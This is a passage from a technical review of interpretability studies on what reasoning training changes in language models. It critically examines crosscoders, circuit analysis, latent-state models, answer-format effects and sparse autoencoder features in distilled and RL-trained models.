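where a_A and a_B are the activations of the base model A and the distilled model B on the same token, and â_A and â_B are the crosscoder's reconstructions of them. Feature k is active with strength fₖ and has the directions dₖᴬ and dₖᴮ in the two models. The last term charges for the length of every active direction, so the crosscoder learns to use few features at a time.

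To find features that belong to one model, Baek and Tegmark compared the sizes of the two directions:

relative decoder norm = ‖dₖᴮ‖₁ / ‖dₖᴬ‖₁

normalised relative norm = relative decoder norm / (1 + relative decoder norm)

‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If a feature has the direction (0.1, −0.1) in the base model and (0.6, −1.2) in the distilled model, the sums are 0.2 and 1.8. The relative decoder norm is then 9, and its normalised value is 0.9. A fully shared feature has a normalised value of 0.5, and one found only in the distilled model has a value of 1.

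Most features scored close to 0.5. A language model described the 100 highest-scoring features, and its descriptions included several kinds of reasoning. One feature was active where a trace gives a result and then "Wait" introduces a doubt about it. Another was active where a trace works through a test case or rechecks a sum.

Baek and Tegmark then tested whether such features affect the model's output. They took four groups of words: "Wait"; "Therefore" and "Thus"; "Alternatively"; and "But" and "However". For each group, they selected features that scored above 0.5 and were often active on those words, and set them to zero. This significantly lowered the words' logits (their raw scores before conversion into probabilities) in the distilled model but hardly changed them in the base model. Adding a single feature's direction could also change how long the distilled model reasoned. When asked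 for 5 − 1, one steered model worked through the problem with coins, a number line, fingers and apples, and kept doubting its answer.

This looks like good evidence that distillation built new features, because the features are absent from the base model and matter in the distilled one. The steering and ablation support the claim that they matter, but the claim that they are absent from the base model depends on the crosscoder.

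### How a crosscoder can mistake a shared feature for a new one

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which a crosscoder with this kind of loss can go wrong. In one, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty on length can push a direction to zero when the feature is present but weak. Suppose that on a single token a feature contributes a length c to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length u. The feature then adds (c − u)² + u to the loss, which is smallest at u = c − 0.5, or at u = 0 if c is below 0.5. A feature that contributes 2.0 in the distilled model and 0.4 in the base model is therefore reconstructed with lengths of 1.5 and 0. It looks exclusive to the distilled model, although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

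The other fault, latent decoupling, can affect strong features too. Suppose both models have a correction feature with a direction of length 1, active at strength 2. A single shared feature has a sparsity penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The crosscoder can instead learn two features, one only in the base model and one only in the distilled model. Their combined penalty is 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4, and they reconstruct both activations equally well, so the loss is the same as with the shared feature.

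The split version even has an advantage when the two models use the same direction at partly different places in the text. An accurate dictionary would then need three entries: one for the places where both models use the direction, and one for each model's additional places. Two exclusive entries give the same training loss and leave room in the dictionary for something else. But the redirection view predicts that a base model and a student will use the same direction on different occasions, so a crosscoder of this type could turn evidence for redirection into apparent evidence for new features.

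To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling. They take a feature's direction in the fine-tuned model and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits each model's activations. If β is 0.05 for the base model and 0.9 for the fine-tuned one, the ratio is about 0.06 and the feature is close to exclusive to the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 1 means that both models have the feature. They apply the test separately to the part of the activation that the crosscoder reconstructs, which reveals decoupled features, and to the part it misses, which reveals shrunken ones.

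Minder and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and its chat-tuned version. The standard crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. They report similar effects with ProRL's model, which had been distilled and then trained by reinforcement learning. BatchTopK, a different crosscoder design, keeps only the most active features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize the length of a feature's vectors. It therefore tends to learn one shared feature rather than two exclusive ones, and most of the features it labelled as exclusive passed. Some of these responded to false statements by the user, and others to particular kinds of request that the model refuses. So fine-tuning can produce features that the test doesn't detect in the base model, at least when it turns a base model into a chat assistant.

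Baek and Tegmark trained their crosscoder with the loss that can produce both faults, and their other evidence doesn't rule the faults out. If a feature has been decoupled, the base model's version is a separate entry in the dictionary, so removing the distilled model's entry would leave the base model unaffected, as happened in the ablation. Baek and Tegmark also found that some of the 100 features most specific to the base model were active in reasoning passages. They argue that these features only represent the word "wait", partly because they could not steer the base model into correcting itself. However, Ward, Lin and colleagues couldn't make Llama-3.1-8B backtrack either, even with a direction that came from its own activations and worked well in its distilled version. Failing to steer the base model therefore does not show that it lacks the feature.

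The ablation also has a simpler problem. A score above 0.5 means the feature's vector is longer in the distilled model, so setting the feature to zero removes more from that model than from the base model. For a feature that scores 0.9, it removes nine times as much. Selecting features by this score therefore built in some difference between the two models in the effect on the logits.

Baek and Tegmark found a higher average score for the 14B pair than for the smaller ones, and suggest that larger students may develop more features of their own. But DeepSeek made the 14B student from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 and the two smaller ones from Qwen2.5-Math, so the pairs differ in more than size. Larger activations in the fine-tuned model can also raise all the scores, as Minder and colleagues observed with Gemma.

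Standard crosscoders also tend to miss features exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) attributes this to the training loss, which falls more when a feature helps reconstruct both models than when it helps reconstruct only one. The paper's design reserves part of the dictionary for each model's exclusive features. On artificial data with 102 exclusive concepts among 2,048, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives. It always labels some features as exclusive, because the researcher sets their number in advance.

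Even a better crosscoder would leave open whether fine-tuning created a feature or made an existing one active in different places. Minder and colleagues say that their method cannot distinguish these two cases, and the building and redirection views differ mainly over which one occurs.

### Attention heads that join the circuit

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for new components instead of new directions. They treated the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with an edge from each component to any later one that takes its output as input.

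Testing millions of edges one at a time would take too long, so they estimated the importance of each edge with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It needs a "clean" text that shows the behaviour and a "corrupted" one that doesn't. For an edge from component u to component v,

score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · average of ∂L/∂(input of v)

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted texts, and L measures how far the model's predictions are from those on the clean text. The gradient ∂L/∂(input of v) describes how strongly L responds to a small change in what v receives. If the output of u differs by (0.5, 0) and the average gradient is (0.8, 3.0), the score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 3.0 = 0.4. The method averages the gradient over a series of blends between the two texts, since at the clean text itself L is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

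Park and colleagues defined the circuit as the 5,000 highest-scoring edges. They call an attention head emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the baseline's. Distillation kept about two-thirds of the heads and all the feed-forward blocks in the baseline's circuit, and added many emergent heads.

To track how attention heads emerge during training, Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and computed a circuit every 100 steps. Under supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed to the end. Under GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, heads came and went as the reward rose and fell, and the circuit at step 2,500 had only one emergent head. Park and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning and distillation build new pathways, while GRPO mostly makes better use of old ones.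 They connect the GRPO result with reports that reinforcement learning changes few weights.

The contrast is less clear than it looks. The learning rate in the main runs was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning (4 × 10⁻⁵) than for GRPO (10⁻⁶), and smaller steps would move fewer heads into or out of the circuit. If many heads lie close to the circuit's cut-off, small changes in their scores would also make them enter or leave it. And when Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO added many more heads after step 500, more like supervised fine-tuning.

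The choice of texts raises a further doubt. For the reasoning model, the clean text was an answer in its own style, beginning with something like "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted text was an answer in the baseline's style. For the baseline, the two were reversed. The resulting circuits therefore show which components respond to a difference in how an answer is written. Some of the emergent heads may well contribute to reasoning, but others may only help the model continue in a conversational tone.

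To test whether the emergent heads matter, Park and colleagues zeroed the outputs of 5 to 10 of them at a time in two distilled models. For comparison, they did the same with heads found only in the baseline's circuit and with heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
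|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| Baseline heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| Baseline heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

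Park and colleagues cite the smaller model's drop from 30.0 to 26.6 as evidence that its emergent heads matter. In the larger model, the same operation raised the score from 40.0 to 53.3. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the smaller model went from nine correct answers to eight and the larger one from twelve to sixteen. Every AIME score in the table is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which is consistent with one attempt per problem.

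The models choose their words partly at random, so the scores from two runs of the same unaltered model will also differ. With one attempt at each of 30 problems and an accuracy of 30%, the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores can be as large as √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or about 12 percentage points. A fall of 3.3 points is far too small to distinguish from chance, and a rise of 13.3 points could also be due to chance. Fifty attempts at each problem would be enough to put a fall of 3.3 points two standard errors from zero.

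Comparing the effects of removing different groups of heads is more informative than the size of any one effect. In the 7B model, removing baseline heads or TriviaQA heads raised the 2024 score about as much as removing emergent heads did. Losing almost any handful of heads is unlikely to make a model better at competition mathematics, so the unaltered model probably scored low by chance. In the 1.5B model, removing baseline heads did more damage on GPQA and AMC than removing emergent heads, and removing TriviaQA heads destroyed the model's performance.

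Setting a head's output to zero is also crude, because later layers were trained with some output from it. A gentler method replaces the output with its average. When Park and colleagues tried this on the 1.5B model, removing either five emergent heads or five baseline heads lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50.

They also made heads stronger or weaker in the baseline model, with equally puzzling results. Amplifying by 30% a group of heads that had emerged under GRPO raised the score on MATH from 56 to 60, but halving the output of the same heads raised it to 63.

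A final experiment, by Park and colleagues, counts against the idea that some attention heads are dedicated to reasoning. They studied Qwen3-8B, which learned to reason by distillation and can answer with or without a reasoning trace. They found no heads that were active only when it reasoned, and the circuit it used without a trace contained more heads than the one it used with a trace.

### Reasoning as movement between hidden states

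Training could also leave individual features and heads mostly unchanged but organise their activity in a new way over the course of a trace. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (Harrasse, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace as a path that switches between a few latent states, each with its own rule for what comes next. One state might correspond to calculating and another to checking.

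They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each sentence, at one layer, and compressed it into a shorter vector z. A small network did the compression, trained to place neighbouring sentences of a trace close together and distant ones far apart. The model of the path then has two equations:

P(sₜ₊₁ = j | sₜ = i) = Tᵢⱼ

zₜ₊₁ = A z_t + b + noise, with A and b set by the current state sₜ

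The table T gives the chance of moving from each state to each other state. The second equation gives the position of the next sentence. Suppose z is a single number and A is 0.5 in both states, while b is 1 in the calculating state and −1 in the checking state. Without the noise, a trace that starts at 0 in the calculating state moves to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. If it then switches to checking, it moves to −0.125 and continues toward −2. If the chance of staying in the same state is 90%, the trace spends an average of ten sentences in each state before switching.

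The states can't be observed directly, so a fitting procedure alternates between estimating which state each sentence belongs to and updating the equations from those estimates. The number of states is chosen using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

Harrasse and colleagues fitted such a system to each of four base models and to its reasoning counterpart. Each cell in the table gives the base model's value, then the reasoning model's. The effective number of states is lower than the actual number if the model uses some states rarely. "Distance from random" is the average total variation distance between the rows of T and the uniform distribution. The spectral gap is smaller when the current state's influence fades more slowly.

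| Base model | Reasoning training | Effective states | Chance of staying | Distance from random | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation only | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation only | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation only | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
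| Qwen2.5-32B (with QwQ-32B) | Both | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

The distance from random rose in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues treat this as their most consistent evidence that reasoning training gives the transitions more structure. But the measure adds little to the two columns before it. If a model stays in its state with probability p and is otherwise equally likely to move to any of the other K − 1 states, the distance is exactly p − 1/K. With the table's averages, this formula reproduces all eight reported distances to within 0.02. The distance grew in the Llama pair because the model stayed in its states for longer, and in the two smaller Qwen pairs because the fitted system had about twice as many states. The increases are therefore not separate evidence that the trained models choose their next state in a more orderly way.

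The states seem to correspond to the sentences' roles in the reasoning. When another language model labelled the sentences by role, one state of the distilled 1.5B model contained 78% of the sentences that express uncertainty and 68% of those that check earlier work.

Harrasse and colleagues also ran several controls:

- **Correct answers only.** On grade-school problems that both models in a pair solved, the average stay in a state still rose from 2.2 to 4.7 sentences for the 1.5B pair and from 2.9 to 8.7 for the 14B pair.
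- **Shuffled sentences.** With the order of sentences randomised, the distilled 1.5B model's average stay fell from 6.1 sentences to 2.1, and the switching model predicted the next position worse than a single linear rule did.
- **A different compression.** When they trained the compressing network on random pairs of sentences instead of neighbours, the distilled models still stayed in their states longer than the base models in all 12 comparisons.
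- **No built-in persistence.** Removing an assumption in the fitting procedure that favours staying in a state changed the results very little.

These controls make it unlikely that the states are a by-product of the method. The shuffling test is the least surprising of them, since shuffling the sentences of any coherent text removes its structure, and it did so for the base models' traces too. In the original order, allowing several states improved the predictions for both base and reasoning models. The improvement was larger for the base model in all six comparisons on the two main mathematics benchmarks, which weakens the claim that reasoning models have the richer structure.

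Each model generated its own traces, and none of the controls gives both models the same text. A distilled model's traces contain long passages of checking and reconsidering that a base model seldom produces. Because activations depend on the text, a base model processing the distilled model's traces might pass through much the same states. Ward, Lin and colleagues ran both of their models on identical traces for this reason. Without that comparison, the longer stays could come from the text as easily as from a new internal organisation.

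### A reward explanation for models trained without rewards

Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could explain why the states persist. A reward for the whole attempt favours strategies that a model carries through, so continuing with the current strategy should on average be worth more than dropping it. Suppose its value exceeds that of every alternative by at least γ, and that the model picks among K strategies with a randomness β. The chance of continuing is then at least

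1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−γ/β))

With five strategies and γ/β = 3, this is about 83%. They argue that pretraining creates no such pressure, because predicting the next token does not reward consistency over time.

Three of their four reasoning models, however, learned only by predicting the next token of R1's traces. If next-token prediction creates no pressure towards persistence, these models can only have picked it up by imitating traces that already showed it. The fourth model, QwQ-32B, was trained with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, and its distance from random rose less than in any other pair.

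Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 of R1's traces, again without rewards, to show the states emerging during training. The effective number of states on the harder mathematics benchmark rose from about 2 to 9 in the first quarter of training. The chance of staying in a state fell over the run, contrary to what the explanation predicts. Comparing checkpoints from before and after a reinforcement learning stage would test the explanation directly.

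### Moving the states into a base model

In the most ambitious experiment, Harrasse and colleagues tried to give a base model the reasoning model's states without changing the base model's weights. Every 20 tokens, they found which of the reasoning model's states was nearest to the base model's current activation, looked up the most likely next state, and added a vector that pushed the base model towards it. The chance of staying in the same state is around 80%, so the most likely next state is usually the current one, and the intervention would mostly have held the model there.

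The steering test used problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Given eight attempts with steering, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 60% of such problems from GSM8K and 24% from MATH-500. Llama-3.1-8B solved 46% and 33%.

The base model scores zero in the comparison only because the problems were chosen from those it had failed in all eight attempts. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. The base model would therefore have solved some of the "hard" problems in eight more attempts without steering. A fair baseline would include new unsteered attempts and attempts steered in random directions with the same strength.

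If the improvement holds up against such a baseline, it will support the view that training redirects existing machinery at least as much as the view that it builds new machinery. A base model that solves harder problems after an occasional push must already have most of the machinery. Harrasse and colleagues come close to this reading. They used the system fitted to each model to predict the other model's path. The base model's system fitted reasoning traces 25% less well on average than the reasoning model's own system, while the reasoning model's system fitted base traces 17% less well than the base model's own. They take the difference to mean that training reorganised and refined dynamics that the base model already had.

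## The case that much of the change is wording and format

A reasoning model writes differently from its base model, so comparing the two may reveal differences in writing rather than reasoning. This doubt already applied to the circuits that Park and colleagues found and the states that Harrasse and colleagues described. The third view goes further and holds that the training itself may mostly change how a model words and formats its work.

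Both kinds of training favour changes in wording and format. Distillation trains the student on the teacher's tone as much as on its mathematics. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer gets no reward if the checker can't find it, so a model that often reaches the right answer can raise its reward fastest by putting that answer in the place the checker reads.

### Correct answers that the grader missed

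Evaluation programs usually read a model's answer with an extractor, which searches the text for a pattern such as a letter inside a LaTeX box. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much this matters. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B", and its successor, trained by reinforcement learning alone, put the same B in a box. An extractor that reads only boxes marked the base model wrong.

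Lyu scored each model's stored outputs twice, once with an extractor from public code and once with an extractor that accepts a stated answer in either form:

format gain = gain under the public extractor − gain under the fixed extractor

On 500 school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, reinforcement learning raised measured accuracy by 30.6 percentage points with the box-only extractor, but by 9.8 points when the fixed extractor was used on the same outputs. The other 20.8 points were due to format. Across three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics and four pairs of 7B models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. Format accounted for 82% of the pooled gain, or 77% when Lyu had language models read the responses instead.

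These gains come from Lyu's own set-up, which applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' developers don't use them for. The format gain under box-only extractors was close to zero on the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, where both the base and the trained models boxed 96–97% of their readable answers. It was also almost absent in a 32B pair from another project, whose base model boxes its answers when asked.

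Models learn format early in training. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) describes a GRPO run that rewarded format alone. For the first 15 steps, accuracy rose just as it did with a reward for correct answers, and the paper attributes about 85% of the improvement in this phase to format. Accuracy then hardly rose, even after 100 steps, so the later gains from rewarding correct answers must have come from something other than format.

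The changes in wording are also selective. According to *Sparse but Critical* (2026), reinforcement learning substantially changes the next-token probabilities at only a few positions, and even there it mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared two trained versions of Qwen3-14B with the base model. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas supervised fine-tuning shifted many kinds of token, including some irrelevant to the task. Even a one-word change can affect the substance of a solution, since writing "But" instead of "So" may send the rest in a different direction.

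### Testing whether a feature represents reasoning

Wording can also mislead researchers who look inside the model. Many studies search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for features that are more active on reasoning traces than on other text, and call the results reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to prove such labels wrong. By their definition, a genuine reasoning feature has to meet three conditions:

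- **Reasoning specificity:** it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains typical phrases such as "therefore".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

To find candidates, they took passages of 64 tokens from reasoning traces and from ordinary web text, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage. They ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread:

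d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A feature that averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 2.5, has a Cohen's d of 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. Ma and colleagues kept the top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and set of traces.

They then tested the second condition by token injection. For each candidate feature, they inserted three of the tokens on which it was most active into passages of web text, and calculated d again for the passages with and without the insertion. They also tried inserting short sequences of tokens, and classified each feature by its strongest effect. They counted a d of at least 0.2 as a response.

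In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of candidates responded. Including another eight configurations, with other models or other ways of ranking features, widens the range to 43–96%. The table gives the percentage that responded for each model under the main ranking, with ranges where three layers were tested.

| Model | Kind | Mathematics traces | General traces |
|---|---|---|---|
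| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning model, distillation only | 77 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base model | 83 | 67 |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | Chat model | 89–90 | 72–79 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | Chat model | 45–79 | 56–83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Base model | 56 | 43 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base model | 46 | 43 |

Some of these responses were weak. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, only 46% of candidates on the mathematics traces and 25% on the general ones showed a large effect.

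For the features that did not respond, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the passages that most activated each feature. They had it propose an explanation of what the feature detects and then write two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fit the explanation, which counted if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the feature's maximum on reasoning text. The second was a rewording of the original reasoning, which counted if activation fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each.

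One feature of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct was active on passages that plan an explanation step by step, and also on a text about tourists who first need to cross a jungle to reach some ruins. It was inactive on rewordings without "first" and "need to", and Gemini classified it as a detector of a sentence pattern. None of the 248 features that Ma and colleagues tested this way across the main configurations passed.

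### Why a sparse dictionary favours a fixed cue

Ma and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why this happens. Suppose every reasoning passage contains one fixed cue, such as the word "Wait", along with content that varies from passage to passage. They write the activation vector as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and a its strength. The vector g is random and spreads evenly over n other directions, each at right angles to the rest, and b sets its overall size. The average squared length of the varied part, its energy, is b².

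The dictionary contains all n + 1 directions, so it could reproduce h perfectly. But it also pays for every active entry. It picks the entries z that minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ·(sum of the absolute values of z)

where W holds the directions and λ is the price of activity. The penalty causes the same shrinkage as in crosscoders: every component loses λ/2 of its size, and anything smaller than λ/2 becomes zero.

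Take a = b = 1, n = 100 and λ = 0.4, so that the cue and the varied part have equal energy. The dictionary reduces each component by 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its energy. The varied part is spread over 100 directions, so a typical component is only 1/√100 = 0.1, and the dictionary sets about 95 of the 100 to zero. The theorem bounds the fraction of the varied energy that remains:

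fraction ≤ 2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution. Here u is 2 and the bound is about 5%. The exact formula in the proof gives 1.2%. The fraction falls roughly exponentially as n grows, while the cue still keeps 64%.

The theorem describes one mechanism and doesn't establish that trained dictionaries work this way. It assumes that the varied content has no structure. If checking a sum and checking a unit each had its own direction, a dictionary could learn an entry for each. Many recent dictionaries also have no such penalty and instead keep a fixed number of the strongest entries. Ma and colleagues prove a similar bound for these, but with 32 entries and 100 varied directions it exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out.

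### Replies to the falsification tests

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, and some of the counterexamples are debatable. Working out that one has to cross a jungle before reaching the ruins is arguably simple reasoning about means and ends. Some of the rewordings also turn a solution into a description of one. A feature that tracks the act of planning, rather than particular phrases, could therefore respond to the solution but not to the description.

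The tests also examine features one at a time. If a model represented "this step is wrong" through five features, each tied to a different way of expressing doubt, each feature would fail the paraphrase test, though the five together might track errors well. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning could be spread over many features or mixed with cues in a single feature. Their 64-token passages are also too short to include most complete corrections.

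Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, suggest that the problem is partly how researchers train dictionaries. An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct the vector at each token, so it has to use entries to represent the token itself. They instead trained a dictionary to reconstruct the average of the vectors over 32 to 512 tokens. With the cue words removed from the text, this dictionary detected 66% of backtracking passages, compared with less than 5% for two token-level dictionaries. The model was Qwen3.5-9B-Base, so a base model's activations can distinguish backtracking by more than its vocabulary. But this base model is recent and may have learned the distinction from other models' reasoning traces.

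Wording can also be part of how reasoning works. After a language model writes "Wait", that word becomes part of its input, and the model has to continue a text in which someone has just noticed a problem. A feature that responds to "Wait" could be the first step of a real correction. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple wording changes substantially raised benchmark scores. They take this as a reason to distrust steering experiments, but it also suggests that the words help produce the answer.

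The study's most important limitation for understanding what training changes is that it doesn't compare any model before and after training. Candidate features responded to inserted tokens about as often in Llama-3.1-8B as in its distilled student, but the two models were tested with different dictionaries and at different layers. The results therefore weaken many claims that training built a reasoning feature, but they don't establish that training changed only wording. They also don't apply directly to the backtracking direction of Ward, Lin and colleagues, which was computed from averages without a dictionary.

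### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, did follow a model through training. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 600 steps and saved 13 checkpoints. Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would number their features differently, so Du and colleagues pooled the activations of all checkpoints and trained one dictionary of 12,288 features on them. They then measured how much each feature's average activation had changed by the end:

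drift = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation at the start

About ten features accounted for most of the drift. The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27 of 28. Du and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a focused change near the output. But changes accumulate in the residual stream, so some of the drift at layer 27 may have begun in much earlier layers.

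The features that grew were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the beginnings of new steps. The features that shrank were active on connecting text and on the people, objects and units in a problem. Du and colleagues describe this as a shift towards formatting, but operators are a doubtful example because a model that writes more of them may also be calculating more.

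To separate format from reasoning, they scored each output in three ways. Strict accuracy counts a correct answer only if it is inside the tag or box that the training reward required. Lenient accuracy counts any correct answer. The tag rate is the share of outputs with a valid tag or box, whether or not the answer is right. They then added the directions of the amplified features to the untrained model's residual stream at layer 27, at different strengths.

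| Condition | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before training, steered at strength 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Before training, steered at strength 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At strength 10, steering matched the trained model on strict accuracy and tag rate, and random directions produced no such peak. According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain, but by these figures it recovers slightly more than the full gain in strict accuracy.

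Training made the model much better at presenting answers but hardly changed its lenient accuracy. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would mean that correct answers rose from 33 to 37, a difference well within chance. So training produced almost no gain in reasoning for the steering to reproduce. The experiment is good evidence that a few directions control format, but it can't show whether format also accounts for larger gains.

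The reward's design also caused much of this result. Only answers in a tag or box received a reward, and the starting model produced one in fewer than a tenth of its outputs. Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt already elicited the required format with high probability before training, so a similar run with that prompt could have gained much less from format.

Format also changed first. About 86% of the total amplification happened in the first 50 steps, which is consistent with the early plateau of the format-only reward.

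### What longer training adds

Du and colleagues attributed the later plateau in their run to a learning rate that shrank towards zero. When they kept the rate constant and trained for 2,000 more steps, strict accuracy reached 40.8% and the tag rate reached 98.3%. Lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest gain in real reasoning.

They say that this run continued from the levelled-off checkpoint, but their table lists the 30.0% as the base model's score. The model's tag rate at that point, 10.8%, also looks like an untrained model's. The rise may therefore cover all of training. If the test again had 120 problems, the model gained 13 correct answers. That is slightly less than two standard errors when the two scores are treated as independent, so the result is only suggestive. It also illustrates a limit to what format can contribute, because once nearly every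 answer is in its tag, accuracy can rise further only if more answers are right.

Another result is harder to explain as a change in format. Du and colleagues identified a small group of features linked to arithmetic. Removing them from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of formatting features changed that accuracy by less than one percentage point. Without the arithmetic features, the model still wrote orderly steps but got numbers and intermediate results wrong.

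Holding the same features at a fixed level in the untrained model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added in that comparison. The trained model kept these features active as it wrote, but in the untrained model they faded. Training may have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already start, which is closer to redirection than to a change of wording.

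Du and colleagues also put a few worked examples in the prompt, which can teach a model the expected form of an answer without changing its weights. On GSM8K, this raised the untrained model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, closing 97% of the gap to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, it raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, closing only 36% of the gap to the trained model's 61.4%.

They took a similar approach to individual problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They found 29 GSM8K problems that this model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once, and on average 23.5% of its attempts succeeded.

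None of this rules out new features. Du and colleagues designed a synthetic test, with target features known in advance, to find out whether reinforcement learning can create them, but they report no results from it. Their dictionary leaves about half of the variance in the activations unexplained. They also measured drift at the last token of the prompt, so they would have missed a feature that appears only in the middle of a solution.

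### Tic-tac-toe, where every best move is known

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used tic-tac-toe, a task in which they could define the relevant concepts exactly. The game has 5,478 reachable positions, and a program can find the best moves in each. They trained three chat models of 0.5B to 1.5B parameters with GRPO, rewarding legal moves, the right format and, in the main task, one of the best moves.

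Format explains little of the improvement here. When Nagar and Tan forced the untrained models to use the required template, the models found a best move in 0.4–8.0% of positions, compared with 27–76% for the trained models. But much of the increase probably comes from learning the rules and the numbering of the squares. Even when asked only for a legal move, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B gave one 11.7% of the time. In positions with at least five legal moves, a player choosing among them at random would find a best move 39% of the time, while the trained model found one 64% of the time.

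Nagar and Tan then looked for four properties of the board in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They compressed the activations into a two-dimensional map and calculated an F-statistic, which is higher when a property separates the boards more cleanly along the map's main axis. They also tested how well they could read each property from the raw activations, where a score of 0.5 is again no better than guessing.

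| Property | F-statistic, before → after | Readability, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 274 → 2,330 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Strategic situation, such as "must block" | 82 → 194 | 0.69 → 0.68 |
| Boards that are rotations or reflections | 26 → 12 | 0.70 → 0.70 |

Information about the stage of the game, which anyone can get by counting the pieces in the prompt, became more prominent. Information about strategy and symmetry didn't increase. Consistent with this, the model chose matching moves on rotated or reflected versions of the same board only 57% of the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that training made the model rely more on facts visible in the prompt and taught it no new strategic concepts.

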